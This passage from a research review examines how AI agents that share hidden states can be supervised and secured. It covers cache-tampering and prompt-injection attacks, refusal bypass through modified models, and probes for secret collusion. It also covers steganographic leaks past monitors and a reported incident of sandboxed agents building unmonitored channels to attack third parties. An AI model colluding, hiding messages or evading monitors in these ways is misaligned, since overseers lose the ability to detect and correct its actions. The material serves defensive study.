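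### An intervention takes the executor into unfamiliar states

A supervisor usually learns from runs that nobody interrupted. Once it undoes an action or adds a warning, the agent is in a situation that may be rare or absent in the supervisor's training data. The supervisor's next score may then be unreliable, and acting on it can make things worse.

Vasudev and colleagues observed a chain of interventions like this. On HotPotQA, the harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly and immediately. After the system undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned it and began an unnecessary search. The critic then predicted failure again, which led to more interventions until the system reached its limit of three. These later predictions may have been right, since an agent that has dropped the correct answer may well fail,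 but the first intervention had helped to cause the predicted failure.

To see how much the critic's judgement mattered, they compared several policies for undoing the actions of Qwen-3-8B:

| When the system undoes an action | Success on HotPotQA |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| When the critic's score exceeds 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's score exceeds 0.6 | 51.0% |
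| As often as the critic would, regardless of its score | 49.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |

Every policy did worse than leaving the agent alone, and intervening with an accurate critic was only slightly better than intervening equally often without one. The smaller differences may be noise. The policy with a threshold of 0.6, for example, scored 54.7% in the main experiment. Waiting until after step 5 to intervene still lowered the score by four points, which partly conflicts with the finding that all the harm came from the first two steps.

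Even if the system had predicted failures well enough to intervene only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by just 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. This avoids interrupting the agent but is unsuitable for tasks with irreversible actions, such as paying an invoice.

When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation of the suspected problem instead of the generic warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Both models still succeeded less often than they did without intervention.

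### A break-even calculation

The earlier formula for the change in the success rate, $p\,r-(1-p)\,d$, becomes more useful for planning if an operator separates how well the supervisor detects failures from how the agent responds. Setting $r = D \times R$ and $d = F \times H$ gives

$$\text{net gain} = \underbrace{p \times D \times R}_{\text{failures rescued}} - \underbrace{(1-p) \times F \times H}_{\text{successes ruined}}$$

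As before, $p$ is the agent's failure rate without intervention. $D$ is the share of failures the supervisor detects, and $R$ is the share of detected failures that the intervention turns into successes. $F$ is the false-alarm rate on tasks that would have succeeded, and $H$ is the share of those false alarms that make the task fail.

The following numbers are illustrative, with $R = 0.3$ and $H = 0.5$ throughout:

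| Failure rate | Detection | False alarms | Rescued per 100 tasks | Ruined per 100 tasks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | +0.8 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | −2.1 points |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.25 | +0.15 points |

The same supervisor helps an agent that fails 20% of the time and harms one that fails 10% of the time. It breaks even at a failure rate of $0.05 / (0.24 + 0.05)$, or about 17%. With the better agent, the supervisor would still do net harm even if it detected every failure, but halving its false alarms would produce a very small net gain. Improving the agent can therefore make a useful supervisor harmful.

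This gets worse when the reader is out of date with the model it reads. If fine-tuning that model lowered the reader's detection rate to 0.6 and raised its false-alarm rate to 0.2, the net gain at a 20% failure rate would fall from +0.8 points to −4.4 points.

The rescue rate can also be close to zero. Khan and Khan tried their language-model companion on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It intervened about once per run on average, but neither model's quality score improved on any of the three tasks. The score depended mostly on the answer's length and basic completeness, so it could have missed some improvements. Even so, a small model may be unable to use guidance that would help a larger one.

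The way to guard against harmful interventions is to test the system with and without them, and Vasudev and colleagues' ALFWorld trial gives this approach some direct support. They warn that a trial on one kind of task probably won't predict the effect on another. They also recommend not intervening in the first two steps, which makes sense for question answering but would be dangerous for an agent whose first action could be a payment. Training the supervisor on interrupted runs might make its later scores more reliable, but a new trial would still be needed to check whether acting on those scores helps.

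## How can shared internal state be altered or leaked, and what protects it?

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can change the state that one model passes to another can cause similar failures deliberately. An attacker who can copy that state may be able to recover the private text it was computed from. What an attacker can do depends on where they have access. In the table, "acting model" means the model that acts on the state, such as a supervisor or the receiver on a latent channel.

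| Exposed point | Access an attacker needs | What the acting model would wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Content the executor reads | The ability to put text on a page or in an email that the executor will open | That a planted instruction is part of the task |
| The executor | Control of the model or of the machine that runs it | That the state reflects the executor's evidence |
| State in transit | The ability to change data on the network or in storage | That this is the state the executor produced for this task |
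| Translation layer | The ability to supply, train or replace the translator | That the translated state means the same as the original |
| The reader (probe, filter or guard) | Knowledge of its weights, or the ability to change its threshold or output | That no alarm means no problem |

Stealing information takes less access than altering it, because a copy of the state is enough.

### Altered state behind a plausible message

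*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a system that answers questions by combining evidence from several models. The *planner* receives the question and notes what evidence the system needs. Each *specialist* receives the question, the planner's notes and its own share of the evidence, then writes a short visible message and passes on its whole KV cache. The *verifier* reads the visible messages and can exclude a specialist, but it can't interpret the caches. The *coordinator* combines the caches and writes the answer. In a text version of the system, the coordinator gets only the visible messages.

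Without an attacker, sharing caches led to better answers than sharing text. On 65 questions from HiddenBench, which tests reasoning from divided information, the system built on Qwen3-4B matched the reference answer exactly 22 times with caches (0.338) and 15 times with text (0.231). That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, the scores were 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text.

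These results don't show that caches are better than text in general. On HiddenBench, the visible messages had at most 32 tokens, while a cache covers everything the specialist read. A single model that received all the evidence as text answered 18 questions correctly, only four fewer than the system with caches. The text system's score of 15 may also be low by chance, because it answered 18 to 21 correctly in tests where one of its specialists was corrupt. Sending the caches also takes about 279 MB per question.

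Brito and Baquero tested the system's security by altering the hidden state of one specialist per question while leaving its visible message unchanged. The unaltered system scored 0.323 in this run (21 of 65). The most damaging alteration that escaped detection lowered the score to 0.077 (5 of 65). The visible messages still looked plausible, and a filter that inspected the caches flagged none of the 65 cases. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the score fell from 0.470 to 0.160, and the filter again flagged nothing.

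This is close to a worst case, because the attacker had full access to the coordinator's weights, knew the correct answers and tailored the alteration to each question. Alterations not tailored to the question also got past the filter but did little harm, with scores of 0.246 and 0.354.

The filter compares the size of the numbers in each specialist's cache with the sizes in the others and excludes at most one outlier. It caught all 65 cases of each of two crude alterations that would otherwise have reduced the score to zero, excluded no unaltered specialist, and brought the score back to at least 0.338. But it can't detect a harmful state whose numbers are of ordinary size. A second filter, which Brito and Baquero trained to recognize altered states, caught none of the 65 cases when the attacker took it into account. The system then scored 0.092, slightly less than the 0.108 it got by excluding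 specialists at random.

Checking the visible messages didn't help much either, even when specialists lied in them. The verifier excluded 33 of 65 lying specialists but also 89 of 188 honest ones, and the score fell from 0.231 to 0.200.

### Signing the cache

Brito and Baquero had more success with an established security method, which checks whether the cache that reaches the coordinator is the one the specialist sent. They use a keyed signature, strictly called a message authentication code because the sender and receiver share one secret key. It works as follows:

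1. When the specialist has finished its cache, software computes a *digest* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number.
2. The software lists this digest in a manifest, together with the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a digest of the visible message and a description of the cache's format.
3. It combines the manifest with the secret key to produce a tag, and sends the tag along with the cache, the message and the manifest.
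4. The receiving software computes both digests again from what arrived, and uses its copy of the key to compute the tag again.
5. If anything differs, it rejects the cache before the coordinator uses it.

With $H$ for the digest and $k$ for the key, the tag is

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{HMAC}_k\big(\text{sender},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{message}),\ \text{format},\ H(\text{cache})\big).$$

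Suppose a specialist looks up a supplier's bank details, and an attacker replaces its cache with one the same specialist produced last week. The old cache is unaltered and its tag is genuine, but its manifest lists last week's session, so the receiving software rejects it. If the manifest didn't include the session, the coordinator might approve a payment to an old account. Cheng and colleagues' test with made-up names showed that a receiver will use facts from the wrong cache.

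Including the visible message prevents a similar trick, in which an attacker pairs one cache with the honest message that belongs to another.

In a replay of recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. The recordings didn't contain the full caches, so the replay compared identities and metadata rather than every cached value. In separate tests on part of a cache, the software rejected a change to a single value. The replay's perfect scores are less impressive than they would be for a probe, because nobody can feasibly forge a tag without the key. They mainly show that the software works as intended.

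An operator also has to decide what the system does after a specialist is rejected. On HiddenBench, the system scored 0.338 when it dropped the rejected specialist and answered from the others, but 0.185 when it used that specialist's visible message instead. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, it scored 0.450 when it dropped the specialist and 0.460 when it used the message, both close to the unaltered system's 0.470.

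Surprisingly, dropping a specialist did not reduce accuracy on HiddenBench, where each specialist holds evidence that the others lack. In another analysis of the same questions, 10 of 21 correct answers became wrong when Brito and Baquero removed one particular specialist. After a failed check, however, they always dropped the last specialist on the list, whose evidence may rarely have decided the answer. Dropping a more important one could reduce accuracy. An attacker who can only damage caches in transit could get a specialist dropped by making its cache fail the check.

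A signature check also fails after harmless changes. If a system compresses or translates a cache in transit, it has to sign the result again, so the operator must trust one more component with a signing key.

### When the attacker controls the sender

The signature would not prevent the fall to 0.077 if the attacker controlled the specialist. The compromised specialist would produce the harmful cache, and its software would sign it with a valid key. The sender, session, model, message and cache would all match the manifest, so the coordinator would accept them. A valid tag shows only that the cache came from someone with the key and hasn't been changed since, so the cache may still contradict the evidence or the visible message. The tag also gives no protection against agents that collude. Brito and Baquero state this limit clearly, and they used the harmful caches only to measure how well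 the system would recover if something else had already identified them.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) tries to close part of this gap by putting a watermark inside the cache. Software adds a small amount $\alpha$ to some of the cache's numbers and subtracts it from others, following a pattern of plus and minus signs that depends on a secret key. To check the watermark, the verifier multiplies the numbers by the same signs and averages them. The cache's ordinary contents mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the watermark.

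For example, take the numbers (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5), the signs (+, −, +, −) and $\alpha = 0.1$. The marked numbers are (0.6, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4). Their average with the right signs is $(0.6 - 0.0 + 0.2 - 0.4)/4 = 0.1$, which equals $\alpha$, while the wrong signs (+, +, −, −) give $(0.6 + 0.0 - 0.2 - 0.4)/4 = 0$. The numbers in real caches don't cancel this neatly, so the verifier uses many more of them and scales the result.

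In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, the watermark check verified all 1,500 handoffs with the right keys and none with the wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it. Including the question in the key reduced the success rate of replaying an old cache from 100% to 0.2%.

Each agent marks its caches with its own secret key, and an attacker who takes over the agent may get that key too. Beheshti and Xu argue that even a compromised agent can't produce a valid watermark without the key, but they acknowledge that their method only partially addresses the case where the attacker has it, through further checks later in the chain. Because agents add to the cache without changing earlier entries, a later check can reveal that one agent has tampered with another's entries, but not whether that agent falsified its own.

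An ordinary signature is a simpler way to detect tampering in transit, and it leaves the cache unchanged. The watermark's main advantage is that it can show which layers someone has altered. In one test, it identified all 17 altered layers and wrongly flagged none of the other 19. But that test compared each altered cache with its original, which an operator would not have.

To trust the sender, an operator needs separate evidence that the sender's machine is running the right model, unmodified. Remote attestation provides that evidence, but it wouldn't protect the system from an unmodified model that has processed malicious input.

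### When a different model reads the untrusted text

Developers train some models to resist prompt injections. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can largely disappear when another model reads the content for them. In their example, a coding assistant has a cheaper model read a web page. The cheaper model returns its KV cache, a translator converts the cache into the assistant's format, and the assistant writes code without processing the page itself.

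Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist instructions planted in text, followed only 0.4% of them when it read the text directly. When a 3-billion-parameter model read the text and passed on a translated cache, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed about 30% of them with the four standard translators and 44.2% with another. The attacker needed only to plant text, without tampering with either model or the translator.

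Better translation probably wouldn't solve this. Baser and colleagues also had Meta-SecAlign-8B continue from an undefended model's cache without translation, and the result suggests that the defence depends on the model processing the untrusted text itself. Having the protected model read all untrusted content itself is therefore the safest arrangement, though slower.

Refusals of harmful requests have a similar weakness. The next table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests when they read the request themselves and when they received it as a cache from a smaller model that no longer refused such requests. The answering models' own weights were unchanged. An operator could create this situation by unknowingly adopting a modified smaller model.

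| Answering model | Reads the request itself | Receives the cache | Receives the cache, with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% |

HandoffGuard, the guard in the last column, runs on the receiver's side and adds a small learned correction to the translated keys and values. Baser and colleagues trained it to make the answering model reply as it would if it had read the prompt itself. The guard brought compliance close to normal, hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests, and added 3.6% to 8.2% to the model's normal prompt-processing time on long prompts. A stronger version lowered compliance to between 9.2% and 16.2% but made Llama refuse 87.4% of harmless role-play requests.

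Baser and colleagues tested the guard only against the modified models they had used to train it, so its effect on other modified models is unknown. It was also less effective against planted instructions. With the guard, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 10.0% of them instead of 29.6%, but this was largely because it refused to answer 24.2% of the affected requests.

An attacker could also target the translator. The same paper shows that a tampered translator can pass tests of accuracy and refusal but still disable refusals in particular circumstances. Besides testing a translator before use, an operator therefore needs to know who trained it and on what data.

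### What a cache reveals about private inputs

A KV cache has separate entries for each token. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), someone who obtains it may therefore be able to reconstruct the prompt word for word, including passwords and personal details. Internal state from deeper in a model can also leak the prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3. Baser and colleagues found that caches translated for another model leak the prompt too.

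An outsider can sometimes learn about a cache's contents without obtaining the cache. A service that reuses caches across customers responds faster to text it has already processed. According to *CachePrune* (2026), this difference in speed can reveal whether another customer has sent a particular piece of text. The service can prevent this by reusing caches only within one user's session, but it then loses much of the benefit of reuse.

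Scrambling can protect caches in storage. *LLMs in Cloud* describes KV-Cloak, a reversible method whose developers report that it reduces reconstructions to noise and barely affects accuracy. But the receiver on a latent channel has to be able to use the cache, so scrambling can't hide private details from it. If the receiver shouldn't learn those details, the sender has to remove them first.

Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a small network to do this. In their tests, each agent has a private input as well as its task, and a second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the private inputs from the shared caches. Training alternates between the two. The decoder's updates reduce its reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$, while LCGuard's updates reduce

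$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task and $\beta$ sets how much privacy counts. LCGuard therefore learns to make reconstruction harder while keeping the cache useful. Once training is finished, the system discards the decoder and applies LCGuard to each cache before sending it.

LCGuard changes each key $K$ by adding a learned correction:

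$$K' = K + W_2\, g\big(W_1\, \text{norm}(K)\big)$$

Here $W_1$ compresses the key to a quarter of its length, $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_2$ expands the result back to full length. The same steps apply to values. Suppose a key is (5, 2), where the first number matters for the task and the second carries a private detail. Adding a correction of (0, −2) gives (5, 0). Because the original key remains part of the sum, the design removes private information only if training has found a correction that cancels it.

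The next table gives results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. A private input counts as recovered if a language model judges that the decoder's reconstruction has the same meaning.

| Protection | Private inputs recovered | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.780 |
| Agents trained to keep private details out of their text | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.612 |
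| Random noise added to the caches | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.285 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.710 |

Training agents to be discreet in what they write barely protected their caches. Random noise protected them but destroyed much of the information the agents needed. LCGuard protected them better, and lowered task accuracy by one point and helpfulness by 0.07. Across the main tests with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, it lowered accuracy by one to four points. On another benchmark, communication with LCGuard was 3.6 times as fast as text, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches.

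The decoder still recovered about a fifth of the private inputs, and a better decoder might recover more. In a separate test of LCGuard, recovery rose from 28.5% with the smallest decoder to 36.5% with the largest. The results for Llama-3.1-8B need checking, because all five methods have identical helpfulness and recovery figures on two different benchmarks.

LCGuard runs on the sender's side, so a compromised sender could skip it. It also doesn't detect tampering. A system that needs tamper detection as well should apply LCGuard first and then sign the result, because changing the cache after signing would invalidate the tag.

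### Protecting the reader

An attacker who knows how a reader works can look for state that it will miss. When attackers knew HandoffGuard's weights, the answering models complied with 73.3% to 87.5% of harmful requests, even with the stronger version of the guard. The same kind of attack succeeded only 9.2% to 12.1% of the time on the two models tested when attackers did not know the weights. Baser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the guard's weights private.

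When the attacks succeeded, the answering model complied, but its activations still represented the request as harmful about as strongly as usual. A separate probe for harmful requests might therefore have flagged these requests.

Secrecy doesn't help if an attacker can change the probe that reads the internal state, for example by raising its alarm threshold. Operators should therefore restrict who can edit the probe's weights, threshold and alarm log, and treat a missing score as a reason to pause rather than as a sign of safety.

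Developers can also undermine a reader accidentally, because a model trained against a monitoring signal may learn to suppress the signal while keeping the behaviour it detects. The usual safeguard is to keep that signal out of training.

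## Can an overseer monitor models that communicate through hidden states?

When two agents exchange hidden states instead of text, a person or text monitor can no longer read how one influenced the other, because the transcript shows only what each agent did afterwards. Gao's information ceiling doesn't apply to a supervisor who reads only that transcript, because the hidden message isn't in it. Access to the agents' internal states can therefore add information, but only because the latent channel removed that information from the text.

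Operators still have good reasons to use such channels. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that LatentMAS uses 50–80% fewer tokens than agents that exchange text and runs 3 to 7 times as fast. The paper then tests whether a platform that hosts the agents can detect collusion over a latent channel.

### A cartel in an auction

In the simulated auction, an auctioneer announces an item and a base price, language-model bidders choose from a list of possible bids, and the highest bid wins. Some bidders form a cartel to keep prices low. One member sends another a hidden state, which software inserts among the receiver's input embeddings. In the attack, this hidden state is a fixed vector that pushes the receiver towards the lowest bid.

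The attack worked on three of the four models. On those three, the share of cartel bids within 5 credits of the base price was 56 to 63 percentage points higher than with independent bidding, and revenue was 11 to 12 credits lower. On the fourth, Vicuna-7B, the share rose by only 17 points and revenue hardly changed.

To find out what caused the low bids, Kaur and colleagues ran the same auctions under six matched conditions:

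| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Independent | There is no cartel and no hidden message |
| Neutral | The channel carries an ordinary message |
| Text collusion | The cartel states its aim in public text, and the hidden message is ordinary |
| Latent collusion | The receiver gets the collusive vector |
| Replaced | The receiver gets an ordinary message from the same partner instead |
| Blocked | The cartel still has its aim, but the hidden message doesn't arrive |

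If bids recover when the platform blocks or replaces the message, the message caused the low bids. If they stay low, the instruction to collude was enough to keep them low without the message.

The monitor, called Verifiable Latent Alignments (VLA), records the hidden states in each exchange and the receiver's score for every possible bid. It gives this record the same identifier as the public bid, so an investigator can match each bid to the message that came before it.

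### Three tests for a hidden message

VLA's *anomaly test* measures how unusual a message is. It learns from neutral exchanges only, because future attacks may not resemble any known example:

$$S_{\text{anomaly}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Here $x_j$ are the $m$ numbers recorded from the sender and receiver, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are their averages and standard deviations in similar neutral exchanges. An ordinary exchange scores about 1, and an exchange scores 9 if every number is three standard deviations from its average.

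The *influence test* measures whether the message changed the receiver's action. It compares the receiver's probabilities for each bid with the message, $p$, and in a matched control, $q$, preferably the blocked condition:

$$S_{\text{influence}} = \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the fall in the expected bid $a$. The second measures any change in the probabilities, even one that leaves the expected bid the same. Suppose a receiver can bid 10 or 20. It bids 20 with probability 0.8 without the message and 0.3 with it. The expected bid falls from 18 to 13, which contributes 5 to the score. The second term adds about 2.9, for a total of about 7.9.

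The *feature test* uses a sparse autoencoder trained on neutral messages. Its score rises when the autoencoder reconstructs a message badly, or when the message activates features that are rare or absent in neutral messages. The test is meant to help an investigator understand an alert, but Kaur and colleagues don't show what any of these features mean.

VLA applies the tests in this order, and a message must exceed the threshold on one before the next counts. A strange message with no effect therefore ranks below one that lowers the bid. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs of agents from the same model family and from different families:

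| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests in sequence | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| Anomaly test alone | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Influence test alone | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Feature test alone | 0.781 | 0.629 |

The combination may do so much better because VLA also records messages that the platform withholds. A blocked message can look as strange as a delivered one, but the influence test can clear it because it had no effect on the bid.

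### How much the auction results show

The scores of 0.993 and 0.854 come from tests that counted both text collusion and latent collusion as positives, so they don't measure how well VLA detects hidden messages specifically. A separate test counted only latent collusion as positive, in markets of 25 to 100 bidders that all used Qwen3-0.6B. AUROC was between 0.917 and 1.000, but the smallest market had just two held-out groups of four exchanges, and the largest had twelve.

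In those markets, the influence test alone scored 1.000 every time, while the anomaly and feature tests scored between 0.5 and 0.667. The monitor's success depended on knowing what the receiver would have done without the message. Kaur and colleagues had a matched control without the message for every exchange they scored. A live platform would have to hold the bid and run the receiver again without the message. That is feasible for a single bid but much harder for models that exchange states at every token, like those in the Bicameral Model, because the platform would have to run a second copy of the whole interaction.

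The receiver was told in its prompt that a private signal would follow and that it should infer the strategic intent, and the collusive vector was always the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents would develop such a code themselves, or whether VLA would detect messages that vary.

Kaur and colleagues report a very low monitoring load. With 100 bidders, VLA inspected at most 20 exchanges, or 0.2% of the 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs. But these were exactly the scheduled exchanges between cartel members. A real platform wouldn't know which bidders belonged to a cartel, so it would also have to inspect honest agents' exchanges and deal with false alarms.

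The platform can also intervene. With full access, it reran cartel senders under neutral prompts and gave receivers the resulting messages. This lowered the share of low bids by 47.3 percentage points and restored the neutral bid distribution perfectly. Perfect recovery was guaranteed because recovery is measured against the same neutral runs that the intervention substitutes. Kaur and colleagues describe it as a sanity check.

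Interventions that need less access are more informative. Telling only the cartel members to act independently lowered the share of low bids by 2 points. A general instruction to all agents lowered it by 29.5 points without access to activations, although the bid distribution recovered by only 2.9%. These figures are rough because each market setting used one random seed and two items.

### Probing a group of agents

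Agents can also collude secretly through ordinary-looking text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether probes can detect this collusion. Its agents exchange text rather than hidden states, so it doesn't test latent channels directly. But a supervisor could read agents' activations in the same way if a latent channel connected them.

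NARCBench has three tiers:

- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a choice. In the collusion runs, two of them first agree in a private channel to push the worse option.
- **Transfer** has 72 runs across six different kinds of task, including sabotaged code review, stock manipulation and slanted news.
- **Stego** has 40 runs of blackjack. In half of them, one agent counts cards and hides the count in table talk, and a partner uses it to decide how much to bet.

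Rose and colleagues train a linear probe on Core to separate colluders from honest agents. Five techniques then turn the agents' scores or activations into one score for the group:

| Technique | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest probe score |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier that reads the scores' variance, range, split and average |
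| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that reads all the agents' activations, ordered by probe score |
| Activation Alignment | The average cosine similarity between the agents' activations |

If the four scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, Peak Suspicion gives 3 and Deception Split gives $2.5 - 0.5 = 2$. If all four agents score 2, perhaps because of the topic, Peak Suspicion still gives 2 but Deception Split gives 0. But Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents are colluding.

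The techniques also detected collusion on Transfer and Stego without retraining. On Stego, the best technique for each of four open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the table talk and was given examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

No technique was best on every task, so an operator who has to choose one in advance can't count on getting the best result. There were also few honest runs. Stego has only 20, so a single false alarm means a false alarm rate of 5%. The evidence is weaker for collusion that agents begin without instructions. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on this kind of collusion in other researchers' environments and found only partial transfer. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, which leaves text monitors little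 to detect.

### Detecting malicious agents

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look for agents that an attacker has compromised. Their system, AcMAS, averages the final-layer activations of agents known to be behaving normally. It then measures how far each agent's current activation $h$ points away from this average $\mu$:

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$

AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues compare it with detectors that analyse the network of messages between agents. They score each method by F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. When agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94 and the message-based detectors 0.72. When agents worked at their own pace, the scores were 0.93 and 0.38. The gap is larger there, probably because the message-based detectors assume fixed rounds.

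When AcMAS flags an agent, it moves the agent's activations back towards the normal average instead of removing the agent. The agents then completed 97% of tasks, compared with 83% when other defences isolated suspected agents. This is useful if the flagged agents are compromised, but a later study casts doubt on what such detectors detect.

### Detecting collusion or the instruction to collude?

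In NARCBench's instructed scenarios, every colluder was told to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

The NARCBench probe did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt the AcMAS detector from its description because the code isn't public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason, but only 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

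Scoring runs after the vote can also inflate results. Rose and colleagues score Core runs at that point, when the outcome is already visible. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that checked for a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Before the vote, the NARCBench probe detected 7% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A probe trained with refusers among its negative examples caught 86% of collusion attempts. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the context and reran the probe on the same replies, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Another probe was trained on agents that all had the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude. It kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so the activations contain some information about the decision.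 At a 1% false-alarm rate, even the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts.

Detecting the instruction can still be useful when the supervisor can't see it, for example because an attacker planted it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, and a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. The refuser-trained probe does much better than text monitors mostly because they don't have access to the instruction. A supervisor that can read all the prompts and private messages could find it there.

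Mohsin and Rahman also fine-tuned some agents to collude without being instructed to. The refuser-trained probe separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its existing threshold it also flagged 21% of the honest runs. An operator would need to set a new threshold, and the results may differ for agents that learn to collude on their own.

### Logging hidden messages

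A platform can keep a copy of every hidden message, as VLA does. The storage needed depends on what the agents send, since a KV cache takes far more space than a single vector. Because caches can reveal private text, the operator also has to protect the log. Kaur and colleagues' results show that logs can support detection when matched controls are available, but the researchers didn't measure how much a log helps without those controls.

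*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) describes how private information could get past a monitor that checks only whether messages look normal. In its example, an assistant on a user's device can read private records and sends tasks to an agent in the cloud. The assistant normally chooses at random between two harmless messages. If compromised, it could instead send one message when a record contains a certain diagnosis and the other when it doesn't. If half the records contain the diagnosis, each message still appears half the time. The cloud agent completes its task as usual, but it can now tell whether a record contains the diagnosis.

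A hidden message could carry information in the same way. VLA's anomaly test could miss the leak because the messages look ordinary, and its influence test could miss it because the receiver's action doesn't change. To find the leak, an auditor would have to compare the messages with the private records that accompanied them, so the log would have to include those records and would be even more sensitive.

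### Keeping a text channel

In Mou, Wang and colleagues' *HyLaT* (2026), each agent's message contains six hidden vectors that carry the explanation, followed by a short text that gives the answer. The table compares three versions of a small Llama model trained on the same data. Three agents debated each question over two rounds.

| What the agents send | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
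|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Hidden vectors, with text only in the final round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |
| Hidden vectors and short text in both rounds | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |

Keeping the short text in both rounds added 15 tokens and 0.8 seconds per question, and accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with text only at the end. The text also lets HyLaT agents work with agents that only use language. But developers have to train the agents for this format, and the system doesn't yet run on serving engines such as vLLM.

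The oversight benefit is plausible but unmeasured. If an agent changes its answer from B to A after hearing from another agent, a person can see the change but not the argument behind it. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the latent channel "remains opaque". They measured accuracy and speed, but not whether the short text helps a supervisor catch more errors or collusion. They also didn't check whether the text agrees with the vectors, and Brito and Baquero's experiments showed that a visible message can stay plausible while the accompanying hidden state is harmful.

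### Limiting what agents can share

An operator can also restrict which agents may exchange hidden states. A group of 100 agents has 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs, but only 100 if each agent may exchange states with just one partner. The operator then has fewer exchanges to check and, perhaps more importantly, knows which agents to examine together. Mohsin and Rahman cite experiments by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several model instances got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

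If only approved pairs of agents can exchange hidden states, other agents have to communicate in text or do without each other's information. Kaur and colleagues used a fixed schedule of pairs but didn't measure this drawback, or whether the schedule reduced collusion. Their schedule paired cartel members with each other, so it made the exchanges easier to monitor but didn't prevent them. A more protective rule would not pair agents whose independence matters, such as an agent that prepares payments and the one that reviews them. Signed state transfer could help enforce the rule by allowing agents to reject states from senders that aren't on the approved list.

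An overseer can also restrict what a channel can carry. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Liu, 2026), agents in a simple game choose their messages from a fixed set of symbols, which a monitor can count. When the system also penalized suspicious patterns during training, observers' average accuracy in interpreting the symbols rose from 85.8% to 93.8%, with no measurable loss of reward, but accuracy was only 3.5% at its lowest point. The study is weak evidence for the approach because the method suits simple choices better than detailed exchanges, and the paper is inconsistent about whether fixed monitoring had a significant effect.

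These limits apply only to channels the operator knows about. Rose and colleagues describe a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which sandboxed agents built their own unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. An operator therefore also has to watch for unapproved connections.
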